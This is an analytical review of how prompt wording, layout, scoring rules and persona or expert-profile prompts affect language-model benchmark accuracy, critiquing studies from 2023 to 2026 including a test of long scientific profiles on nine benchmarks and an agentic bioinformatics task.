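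Likelihood scoring can be stable. In an experiment by Seleznyov and colleagues, the standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B was about 1.5 points with likelihood scoring and 16 points when the model wrote its answer and a program looked for an exact match. Their prompts contained two solved examples, which probably taught the model where the answer should go. Sclar and colleagues also used likelihood scoring for their median of 7.5 points. With exact matching, their median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Unreadable replies therefore cannot explain the 7.5 points, but they probably explain much of the increase. In the Falcon models, accuracy under a layout had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the share of replies that contained any valid answer.

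Changing the scoring also does not make individual answers stable. Human annotators for *Flaw or Artifact?* marked Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The templates therefore changed whether it was right on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions. The paper concludes that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is true of the averages but too strong for single questions.

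*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to rewording of prompts, gives a likely reason for the difference. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the interaction between the template and the question. Few templates are best or worst on every question, so their effects mostly cancel out in the average score.

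### An apparent loss from parse failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under two prompts and reaches the right answer to the same 800 each time. The scoring program can read every reply under prompt A, but under prompt B it marks 80 replies wrong because it cannot read the format of their answers.

If the failures are unrelated to whether the answer was right, 64 of the 80 fall on correct answers. The score under B is then 736 out of 1,000, or 73.6%, an apparent loss of 6.4 points. In general, the loss is the failure rate times the true accuracy, here 0.08 × 0.80. All 64 discordant pairs favour A, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of less than one in a billion billion. The difference in scores is real, but it doesn't show that prompt B made the model worse at the questions.

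A tempting repair is to drop the unreadable replies and compute accuracy on the rest. This works only if the failures are unrelated to correctness:

| The 80 failures fall on | Score under B | Accuracy on readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| right and wrong answers alike | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| right answers only | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| wrong answers only | 80.0% | 87.0% |

The last case is realistic because hard questions tend to produce long replies, which may hit a length limit before the answer. Dropping those replies would make B appear 7 points better even though the two prompts are equally good. It is safer to report the failure rate beside the accuracy and have a person or another model read the failures.

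Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured accuracy and the share of replies that a program could read. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks under five wrappers, which are templates that ask for the answer in different forms, such as plain text or JSON. Each model answered each question five times under each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies. The index in the title is the accuracy under the best wrapper minus the accuracy under the worst. A companion index is the same difference for the share of readable replies.

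| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral (7B) | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

Phi-4's range is as large as the well-known figure for LLaMA-2-13B because of how Phi-4 formatted its replies. When asked for JSON without any Markdown, it began 85% of its replies with a Markdown code-block marker. The program could parse only 2.8% of the replies and scored 0.7% as correct. The most robust model was also by far the largest, but Mehta tested only one model of that size and so cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

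Mehta's results support *Flaw or Artifact?* on the main point, that unreadable replies can account for most of a huge spread in scores. They are weaker evidence about what the models knew. Mehta reports a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and readability, but some of it results from the scoring rule, which counts every unreadable reply as wrong. A regression that adjusted for model, benchmark and wrapper has the same limitation. Mehta also cut off every reply at 24 tokens. One wrapper asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and 24 tokens is not enough to solve most word problems in GSM8K that way. Some replies may therefore have been unreadable because they were unfinished, and a better scoring program would not have found an answer in them.

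Gains from fixing answer format can also be mistaken for better reasoning in work that isn't about prompts. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that raises accuracy by having a small network choose which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. In the original set-up, the gain came only from fixing the format of the answers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the network's first choice was always to run the model as usual.

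### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Researchers also survey models about politics and values, and the answers vary more across equivalent prompts than answers to questions with a correct option. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question in models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They took factual questions from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge, and opinion questions from three questionnaires, including the World Values Survey. They measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer to a question. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

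| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Synonyms affected both kinds about equally, while changes to the layout or the order of the options affected opinions much more. How a model's political views change under different prompts is therefore a poor guide to its scores on a reasoning benchmark. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still scores 1 for consistency, so the score doesn't measure accuracy.

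The consistency of 0.485 across different orders of the options is suspiciously low. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly in every order would have a consistency of at least 0.8. Either the models were weak on these questions, or something went wrong in matching letters to options after the shuffle. The paper names only the model families, so readers cannot check the first explanation against known scores. Shuffling the options had a far smaller effect on QwQ-32B in Ku's LSAT test.

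### Evidence from sweeps about reasoning

Most of these studies hardly tested reasoning. They used classification or multiple-choice tasks, often scored on the first few tokens, and none included a reasoning model. A model that must answer immediately cannot correct an error caused by an odd layout.

The best evidence about written reasoning is the MATH result in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where average scores and rankings were steady across the 12 templates under both kinds of scoring. But the annotators found that GPT-4.1-mini was right under some templates and wrong under others on 32% of the MATH questions they checked. Deliberate random sampling does not explain those changes, because the researchers always took the most likely token. Some templates also came with different solved examples, so wording may not explain all of the changes. In a poster on their study, Seleznyov and colleagues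 added a cleaned version of GSM8K. With long solutions, which method of choosing tokens was steadier depended on the model, and one method could be twice as sensitive to layout as another.

Sweeps show how far arbitrary choices about a prompt can move a score, but they are much less useful for predicting the effect of one particular change. Sclar and colleagues made pairs of small edits in sequence and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. It did in about a third of cases, as often as if the three scores were in random order. Habba and colleagues did find that choosing the best value for each feature separately was a good way to build a prompt, so some features have consistent effects on average. But finding those effects took thousands of combinations, and neither sweep varied whether the model had an expert role. Measuring the effect of a persona requires an experiment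 that adds it to a prompt and changes nothing else.

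## Experiments that give the model a role in a sentence or a short description

In 2023, "act as an expert" became standard advice among ChatGPT users. Two papers from that year supplied much of the early evidence for it, one by measuring accuracy and the other by measuring which answers another model preferred.

### The case for personas in 2023

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo on 12 reasoning benchmarks and scored its answers against an answer key. The researchers assigned the persona through a short dialogue. For arithmetic, the user told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. The researchers generated several in-character replies from the model, picked the most convincing one, and placed it and the user's message before every question.

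Accuracy rose on ten benchmarks and barely changed on the other two, where it was already above 97%. The gains were much larger on tasks where the model did not normally write out its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reasons without being asked | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | no | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Coin flips | no | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
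| Tracking swapped objects | no | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| GSM8K | yes | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | yes | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |

On the three tasks where the model didn't reason step by step unprompted, the role added 41 percentage points on average, and "Let's think step by step" added 36. On the other nine, the role added about 3 points and the step-by-step instruction lowered scores by about 1. Most of the reported gain therefore came from getting the model to write out steps, which reasoning models now do anyway. The 3-point gain on the other nine tasks could come from the role or from the rest of the prompt, since telling the model to teach a student, for instance, may also produce a fuller solution.

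In *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph for each request describing a suitable expert, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure, and then answered in that role. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, without an answer key. It chose the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time. But the expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words instead of 108, and model judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

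*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) applied the same method to reasoning benchmarks and found an average accuracy gain of only 1%. The paper calls this gain significant but reports a p-value of 21%.

More recent evidence also favours expert roles. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that combining an expert role with a step-by-step instruction raised accuracy across tasks and model sizes. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced "expert" with "amateur" or left the word out. Leaving the word out is the fairer comparison, because "amateur" might itself lower accuracy. The paper raises the question of whether such roles still help models trained to reason.

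### 162 roles against no role

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that named one of 162 roles with prompts that named none, using 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations, such as lawyer, and 50 were relationships, such as mother or friend. Each role prompt was a short sentence, such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer", followed by the question. The models included Flan-T5, Mistral 7B and, despite the paper's 2023 date, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are from 2024.

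None of the 162 roles was significantly better than no role. Within individual models, most roles had no significant effect and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in the smaller models, while no role significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than the others.

These results do not rule out a small effect. If a role flipped 10% of one model's answers (241 questions), chance alone would move the difference in score by about 0.6 points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a gain of 1 point, but probably not one of 3 or 4.

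Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy a lot, but this requires using the answer key to pick the role. A question that the model gets right under only 5 of the 162 roles would count as solved. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, even with trained classifiers, they often did no better than picking at random.

### Separating the role from the wording

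An experiment that compares one persona with no persona cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, therefore used an empty prompt and 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant" as controls. The scores for those 30 phrasings show how much the wording matters when the role stays the same.

They tested 162 personas, from a different list than Zheng's, on seven models ranging from Gemma 2B to the January 2024 version of GPT-4. In every model and dataset, accuracy varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, which mostly scored close to the empty prompt. This is good evidence that the content of a role can matter. However, comparing the gaps between the best and worst prompts somewhat overstates the difference, because the expected gap is about 30% wider for 162 prompts than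 for 30, even if both groups vary equally.

The largest gap between the best and worst personas was 38.6 points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The model scored highest as an "asexual person" and lowest as a person with a fascist ideology. Evaluators would not normally choose between these two personas for a benchmark, and a model playing an extremist may give false answers as part of the role. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.6 points.

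The expert personas generally did well only on their own subjects. When Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by average accuracy, "psychologist" came 1st on psychology questions, 20th on social sciences and 56th on MMLU as a whole. But "psychologist" also came 1st on health questions, where the doctors, nurses and other health workers ranked 59th on average. No persona came 1st on MMLU as a whole. These ranks may exaggerate the differences, since prompts with nearly equal scores still get different ranks.

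### Expert roles, names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set out three criteria for how a persona should affect a model's performance. A model given the persona of an expert in the relevant subject should do at least as well as it does with no persona. Irrelevant details, such as a name, should make no difference. Relevant attributes, such as education, should change accuracy in the expected direction. The researchers tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. The tasks included GSM8K, competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro.

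Expert roles did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the best results. Roles written for each question never significantly hurt it, and moderately specific ones, such as "expert in ancient history", helped on 37% of tasks. Gemma 2 27B did worse with very specific roles, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", which hurt on 22% of tasks and helped on half as many.

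Averaged over all models and tasks, a fixed role such as "expert in math" had no significant effect. The significant gains came from more specific roles, which another model wrote after reading the question and which can contain hints. In one example given to that model, the question is about the size of a pizza and the role is an expert in computing the area of a circle. In another, the task is to answer from a passage that contradicts well-known facts, and the role is an expert in using information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That role is practically an instruction on how to answer, so these gains are weak evidence that having a role helps in itself.

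The study tested irrelevant details by giving the model one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours. These had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. But the measure uses only the worst name or colour on each task, which makes a drop more likely. If names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the 12 would still look significantly worse on 26% of tasks. For six colours, the figure is 14%, which is also the lowest rate in the study. Chance cannot explain the highest rate, 59%, which Llama 3.1 70B reached with colours and Llama 3.1 8B with names. A regression across models and tasks also linked irrelevant details to a significant drop, and larger models were no more robust.

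Low-ability roles reduced accuracy only slightly. Each step up in the role's education, from "uneducated" to a graduate degree, added 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole scale. Many of the smaller models showed no significant pattern. On most tasks, models given the role of an expert in an unrelated field did about as well as models given the role of an expert in the right field, which is evidence against the idea that an expert role gives the model access to expert knowledge.

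### A reported loss on MMLU

Hu, Rostami and Thomason reported in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026) that personas do substantial harm. They tested 12 personas on six models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Eight of the personas were specialists, such as a mathematician, and four described behaviour, such as a safety monitor. Each came in three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to about 150.

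Their headline figures for MMLU are 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. The paper does not name the model behind these numbers. It is probably Qwen2.5-7B, which has a baseline of 71.7% in the full results, although those results leave out Mixtral. The full results for the other five models are:

| Model | No added persona | Persona matched to the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
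|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Every model lost accuracy, but it is doubtful that expertise was the cause. Qwen scored 68.3% in science and 63.6% in the humanities both with and without the expert. Its whole loss came from social sciences and other subjects, for which Hu, Rostami and Thomason had no subject expert and used a description of a helpful assistant instead. The unchanged scores in science and the humanities conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy fell in all four categories. The baseline also included a persona, because Qwen's default system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant". Removing that default changed its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

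Llama's result is stranger because its social sciences score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge should fall towards 25%, so the lower score suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring, such as a strong preference for one answer letter.

The two R1-distilled models showed a different pattern on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks scored from 1 to 10 by a judge model. Almost any persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. The researchers suggest that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning habits these models had learned. But the overall gains were small or absent. The Llama version rose from 6.51 to 6.73 with a matching expert and to 6.75 with the average persona, while the Qwen version fell from 6.78 to 6.73 with both. Both models also lost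 accuracy on MMLU, where the scoring method didn't allow them to reason before answering, as reasoning models normally would.

### Do instructions interfere with recall?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. They did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, longer personas should do more harm, and personas should harm factual recall more than step-by-step reasoning.

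Their own data fit the prediction about length: the longest personas lowered scores by 1.7 points more than the shortest did. However, the longer personas also differed in content, and they didn't test neutral text of the same length.

*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives some support to the prediction about facts. The researchers used either a prompt or further training to give small models a "Thinking" personality, which stresses logic, or a "Feeling" personality, which stresses empathy and personal values. In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompts lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only 1.5 and 1.9 points on GSM8K. On BoolQ, where the answer is in a passage, the changes were under 1 point. Training the same personalities into the model changed ARC-Easy accuracy by 0.6 points or less, so the drop seems to come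 more from the text in the prompt than from the personality. But GSM8K also lets a model work through a problem in writing, which may protect it from a distracting prompt.

Other results are evidence against the idea that personas interfere with recall. In *Principled Personas*, expert roles helped or did no harm in history, which depends heavily on recall, but harmed or failed to help in physics and engineering, which involve more calculation. Zheng and colleagues also found no significant effect of any one-line role on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from the same benchmark. If a five-token persona lowered that model's score by 3.6 points by interfering with recall, they should have detected the drop with 2,410 questions.

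Hu, Rostami and Thomason used likelihood scoring for MMLU, so a simpler explanation could also be that the persona shifted the model's preference between answer letters without affecting its knowledge. The solved examples in their prompts may have limited this effect.

A researcher could settle the question by running the same personas on the same questions with both kinds of scoring, and adding a neutral paragraph of equal length as a control. If the neutral paragraph lowered scores as much, the role would not be the cause. If the loss disappeared when the model wrote out its answer, the problem would probably not be recall. The hypothesis is plausible for small models, but there is little evidence for it so far.

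### Personality and model size

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, studied whether larger models are less sensitive to personality, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found neurons associated with each of five traits, such as extraversion, and created the personalities by strengthening or suppressing those neurons while the model was answering, rather than by using prompts.

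On GSM8K and BIG-bench Hard, the typical change in accuracy was largest at 7 billion parameters and fell close to the level of noise at 14 billion. The effect on following instructions stayed large at every size. The change in accuracy grew up to 7 billion partly because the smallest model's scores had little room to fall. Before any steering, that model got only 14% on GSM8K and 12% on BIG-bench Hard, while the 7-billion-parameter model got 82% and 67%.

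The fall at 14 billion parameters is more interesting, because that model started at 90% and 78% and could have lost a great deal. Larger models may reason more robustly, or the same intervention may have a weaker effect in a larger network. We can't tell which with only one model of that size, from one family.

The interventions were also much more disruptive than most prompts. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every personality lowered accuracy on BIG-bench Hard, and suppressing extraversion lowered it by an average of 39.5 points. The personality prompts in Liu and colleagues' study never lowered scores by more than 5.7 points on the benchmarks they used. The study of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the effect of writing "You are an introvert" in a prompt, and its peak at 7 billion parameters may not apply to prompts.

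### Reasoning models in the role of a kindergartener

A low-ability role is a useful test because a model with high accuracy has plenty of room to get worse. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think) six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. The models answered 1,568 multiple-choice questions from school exams, divided equally among four levels from elementary school to A-level, the exams that British students take at about 18.

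The roles changed how the models wrote but had almost no effect on accuracy.

| Model | No role | Average over six roles | Questions above the level of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% |

Instructions that set explicit limits had more effect on two of the models. With a prompt to reply "idk" to questions beyond the role's ability, accuracy on those questions fell to 37% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, but barely changed for OLMo. A lower score with this prompt does not mean that the model became less able, because the prompt is an instruction to withhold answers.

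The results make it less likely that an expert role would help these models much. If a model can still solve an A-level problem after being told that it is five years old, the role probably has little influence on how it solves problems. This inference could be wrong, because the models may be trained to answer correctly whenever they can. Such training would keep a harmful role from lowering their scores, but a helpful role could still raise them.

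Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the reason personas affect some models' accuracy less. In this training, a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. They compared accuracy under 16 personas on MATH-500 and on problems from a harder competition. Accuracy varied less for Qwen3 models, which were trained this way or learned from models that were, than for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. However, these model families also differ in many other ways.

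Their controlled experiment, which trained one base model by several methods, gives weaker support. On MATH-500, the standard deviation across personas was 3.8 points both before and after ordinary training with verifiable rewards. It fell to 1.7 points only when the training prompts also included varied personas. Verifiable rewards may help, but they were not enough on their own in this test.

### Why the results disagree

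Several studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, which makes it possible to compare their results for one model.

| Study | Role given in the prompt | Benchmark | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 162 one-line roles | 2,410 MMLU questions | none significant |
| Hu, Rostami and Thomason | about 5 tokens | all of MMLU | −3.6 points (probably this model) |
| Hu, Rostami and Thomason | about 150 tokens | all of MMLU | −5.3 points (probably this model) |
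| Liu and colleagues | Thinking or Feeling personality | ARC-Easy | −0.9 and −1.4 points |

Differences in model size cannot explain this disagreement, and they explain little elsewhere. The personality prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores less than those of the two 3-billion-parameter models, but Zheng and colleagues did not find that larger models were generally less sensitive. Llama 3.1 70B was also among the models most affected by irrelevant details. GPT-4 was much steadier than GPT-3.5 in 2024, though the two differ in more than size.

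Persona length is not a good explanation for the disagreement between studies either, because they disagree even about single-sentence personas. Longer descriptions may do somewhat more harm, but the evidence comes mainly from one paper with questionable results. That evidence also covers only descriptions of up to about 150 tokens, so it cannot be extended to profiles of thousands of words.

The type of task explains more of the variation in results. Scores rose most when a role led GPT-3.5 to write out steps on puzzles it had been answering immediately. Roles that hinted at the method or topic produced smaller gains. Neither writing out steps nor getting a hint helps much on factual multiple-choice questions, where most studies found little change or lower scores.

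The scoring method is probably the most important factor. The clearest preference for expert answers came from a judge model, and the largest losses came from comparing the probabilities of answer letters. Hu, Rostami and Thomason had Mistral 7B grade its own mathematics answers, and it chose the ones written under a mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. But a stronger judge gave the persona's answers on MT-Bench mathematics an average of 6.10 out of 10, compared with 9.05 for answers written without the persona. The researchers concluded that Mistral was choosing answers because they were longer, and replaced the grading method.

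Even with an answer key, a token limit can distort the measured effect of a persona. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with ten personas, such as a professor from a particular Nigerian state. Personas appeared to hurt GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the most, lowering its score by 8.5 points. But 61% of its multiple-choice replies were empty because its thinking had used up the 300-token limit, and every empty reply counted as wrong. The larger GPT-OSS 120B had the same problem on 29% of its replies. When the researchers repeated those questions with a 4,000-token limit, the model gave a valid letter every time, and the average effect of the personas was 0.3 points.

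## Experiments with long professional profiles and open-ended tasks

Unlike a one-sentence role, a long profile can contain advice about the field. K-Dense's *Your AI Assistant Reasons Like a Generalist. Science Needs a Specialist*, the launch post for a large collection of profiles, argues that a general assistant can explain the classic errors in analysing genetic data but often doesn't check for them. The post claims that a profile makes the assistant check.

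The collection has 503 profiles, one for each profession in science and engineering. The median profile is 2,549 words, or about 4,800 tokens. Most have the same ten sections, including tools, troubleshooting and a checklist for finished work. The bioinformatician's profile, for example, includes a warning that two versions of the human reference genome are not interchangeable.

In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether these profiles raise accuracy. Kassis works for K-Dense, which publishes the profiles. This conflict of interest is less worrying than usual because the main result is unfavourable to the profiles. However, only the profiles are public, so outsiders cannot check the code or the raw answers.

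### Five system prompts

Gemini 3.8 Flash, set to a low level of reasoning, answered every question under five system prompts, with the same user message each time.

| System prompt | Content | What a comparison with the matched profile tests | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | Whether loading a profile helps at all | Whether any long text would do the same |
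| Role sentence | The first sentence of the matched profile | Whether the rest of the profile adds anything | Whether length or advice is responsible |
| General guide | About 18,000 bytes of advice on rigorous science, under the same ten headings | Whether knowledge of the field adds to general advice | Small differences in length and style |
| Mismatched profile | A full profile from another domain, of nearly the same length | Whether the field has to be the right one | Overlap between fields, or harm from the wrong role |

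The mismatched profile is the most useful control because it keeps length and layout almost constant. Some profiles were far from the question's subject, such as a quantum-computing scientist for neurology questions. Others were closer, such as a regenerative-medicine scientist, instead of the usual haematologist, for questions on the lymphatic system. No condition used an empty system prompt or thousands of words of neutral filler, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of length.

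### Accuracy on nine benchmarks

Kassis sampled 4,531 questions from nine science benchmarks and matched each to one of 100 profiles before the main runs. A program marked the answers by fixed rules. The analysis covers the 4,488 questions that received a reply under all five prompts.

| Benchmark | Minimal | Role sentence | General guide | Mismatched profile | Matched profile | Matched minus minimal, in points (95% interval) |
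|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 42.1% | 43.9% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 41.3% | −0.8 (−3.1 to +1.7) |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% | −2.2 (−4.5 to −0.3) |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 92.2% | −0.8 (−2.2 to +0.5) |
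| SciKnowEval (four sciences) | 86.1% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% | −0.7 (−2.1 to +1.0) |
| ClimaQA (climate science) | 82.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 83.3% | +0.9 (−0.9 to +2.7) |
| BioProBench (questions on lab protocols) | 76.0% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 74.7% | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) |
| BioProBench (finding errors) | 70.2% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 68.9% | −1.3 (−4.8 to +2.3) |
| BioProBench (ordering steps) | 66.3% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 65.6% | 66.0% | −0.3 (−4.1 to +3.4) |

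On average, the matched profile scored 0.6 percentage points lower than the minimal prompt, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It also scored 0.5 points lower than the role sentence, 0.9 lower than the general guide and 0.3 lower than the mismatched profile.

The profile appeared to have an effect only on MedXpertQA, where it did worse than the minimal prompt, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval excludes zero only if questions are resampled in groups by body system. Of the 35 pairs of answers in which only one was correct, the minimal prompt was right in 22 and the profile in 13, which is not a significant difference by McNemar's test. None of the 36 single-benchmark comparisons between the matched profile and another prompt was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

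The average result is precise enough that a gain of even 1 point across these tasks is unlikely. Its interval would fit inside the 2-point margin that Ku used for the LSAT, but Kassis set no margin in advance and does not claim equivalence. The intervals for individual benchmarks are much wider, and the model already scored 93% on ChemBench, which left little room for a gain.

### Longer thinking and higher costs

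The model did behave differently with a matched profile, producing 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens, including its thinking. The prompt also added 4,281 to 5,573 input tokens per question. At list prices, a successful reply cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On SuperGPQA, the cost rose from 0.54 to 1.27 cents per question.

The general guide and the mismatched profile raised costs by similar amounts, so the extra output has little to do with knowledge of the right field. A long, structured prompt seems to make this model generate more reasoning, whatever its subject.

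Kassis also ran a sample of SuperGPQA questions three times, and 280 of the questions had complete results. The median thinking phase was about 600 tokens long with the minimal prompt and 1,300 to 1,400 with the profile. The profile's advantage was 1.8 points in the first run, 0.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, so an evaluator who had run only the first might have reported a small gain.

Replacing the one-sentence minimal prompt with the 2,500-word matched profile changed about as many results as rerunning the same prompt. On the full set of 1,193 SuperGPQA questions, the two prompts gave different results on 77, or 6.5%. In the sample used for repeated runs, two runs with the same prompt differed on about 7%.

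### Failed calls that looked like wrong answers

On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, the provider returned an error instead of a reply on 27.9% of calls with the minimal prompt, 14.3% with the role sentence and about 1% with each of the three long prompts. Results from that attempt alone would have made the profile look very successful. The cause of the difference in error rates is unclear, but it cannot be expertise, since the mismatched profile was as reliable as the matched one.

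The size and even the direction of the profile's effect depend on what the evaluator does with the failed calls:

| Treatment of failed calls | Minimal prompt | Matched profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 54.0% | 71.6% | +17.6 points |
| Drop them | 74.9% | 72.4% | −2.5 points |
| Retry them until they succeed | 71.4% | 72.2% | +0.8 points |

Dropping the failures is misleading because they were not random. Once a retry succeeded, the model got about 62% of the failed questions right, compared with 75% of the questions that got a reply the first time. Dropping the failures therefore removed harder questions from the minimal prompt's score and left most of them in the profile's. Retrying is the right way to measure accuracy, as long as the evaluator never retries wrong answers. A business that needs a reply on the first attempt might reasonably care more about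 the first row.

### Bioinformatics problems with tools

Questions with short answers may be a poor test of advice about how to work. Kassis therefore also used 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, a benchmark in which a model must analyse real biological data. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), in a typical problem the model must identify which gene researchers had disabled in a set of samples. The answer is an objective fact about the samples, and the model may use any method to find it.

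Gemini worked as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next over many turns. It attempted every problem three times with the minimal prompt and three times with the bioinformatician's profile. It succeeded in 56.7% of attempts with the minimal prompt and 46.7% with the profile, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7). Its score with the profile was 11.7 points lower in the first run, 18.3 points lower in the second and equal in the third.

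Most of this gap came from the limits on each attempt. The software stopped an agent after 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes and gave it no credit.

| | Minimal prompt | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped at the token limit | 44 | 63 |
| Stopped at the time limit | 17 | 25 |
| Ended within both limits | 119 | 92 |
| Solved | 102 | 84 |
| Solved, as a share of those that ended within the limits | 86% | 91% |

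With the profile, 27 more attempts hit a limit, and only 18 fewer succeeded. The limits could therefore account for the whole difference.

Agents with a long system prompt reach the token limit sooner because the software resends the prompt on every turn and counts it each time. In the first run, agents with the profile took about 21 turns on average. Over 21 turns, a profile of median length would use roughly 100,000 tokens, a sixth of the limit. The agents used about 88,000 more tokens with the profile than without it, so resending the prompt may explain nearly all of the increase.

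Comparing only the attempts that finished, where the profile did better, has the same flaw as dropping unreadable replies. If a longer prompt makes an agent run out of tokens mainly on hard problems, the agent's success rate among finished attempts can rise even though it solves fewer problems overall. A fairer test would give both prompts enough tokens and time to finish nearly every problem.

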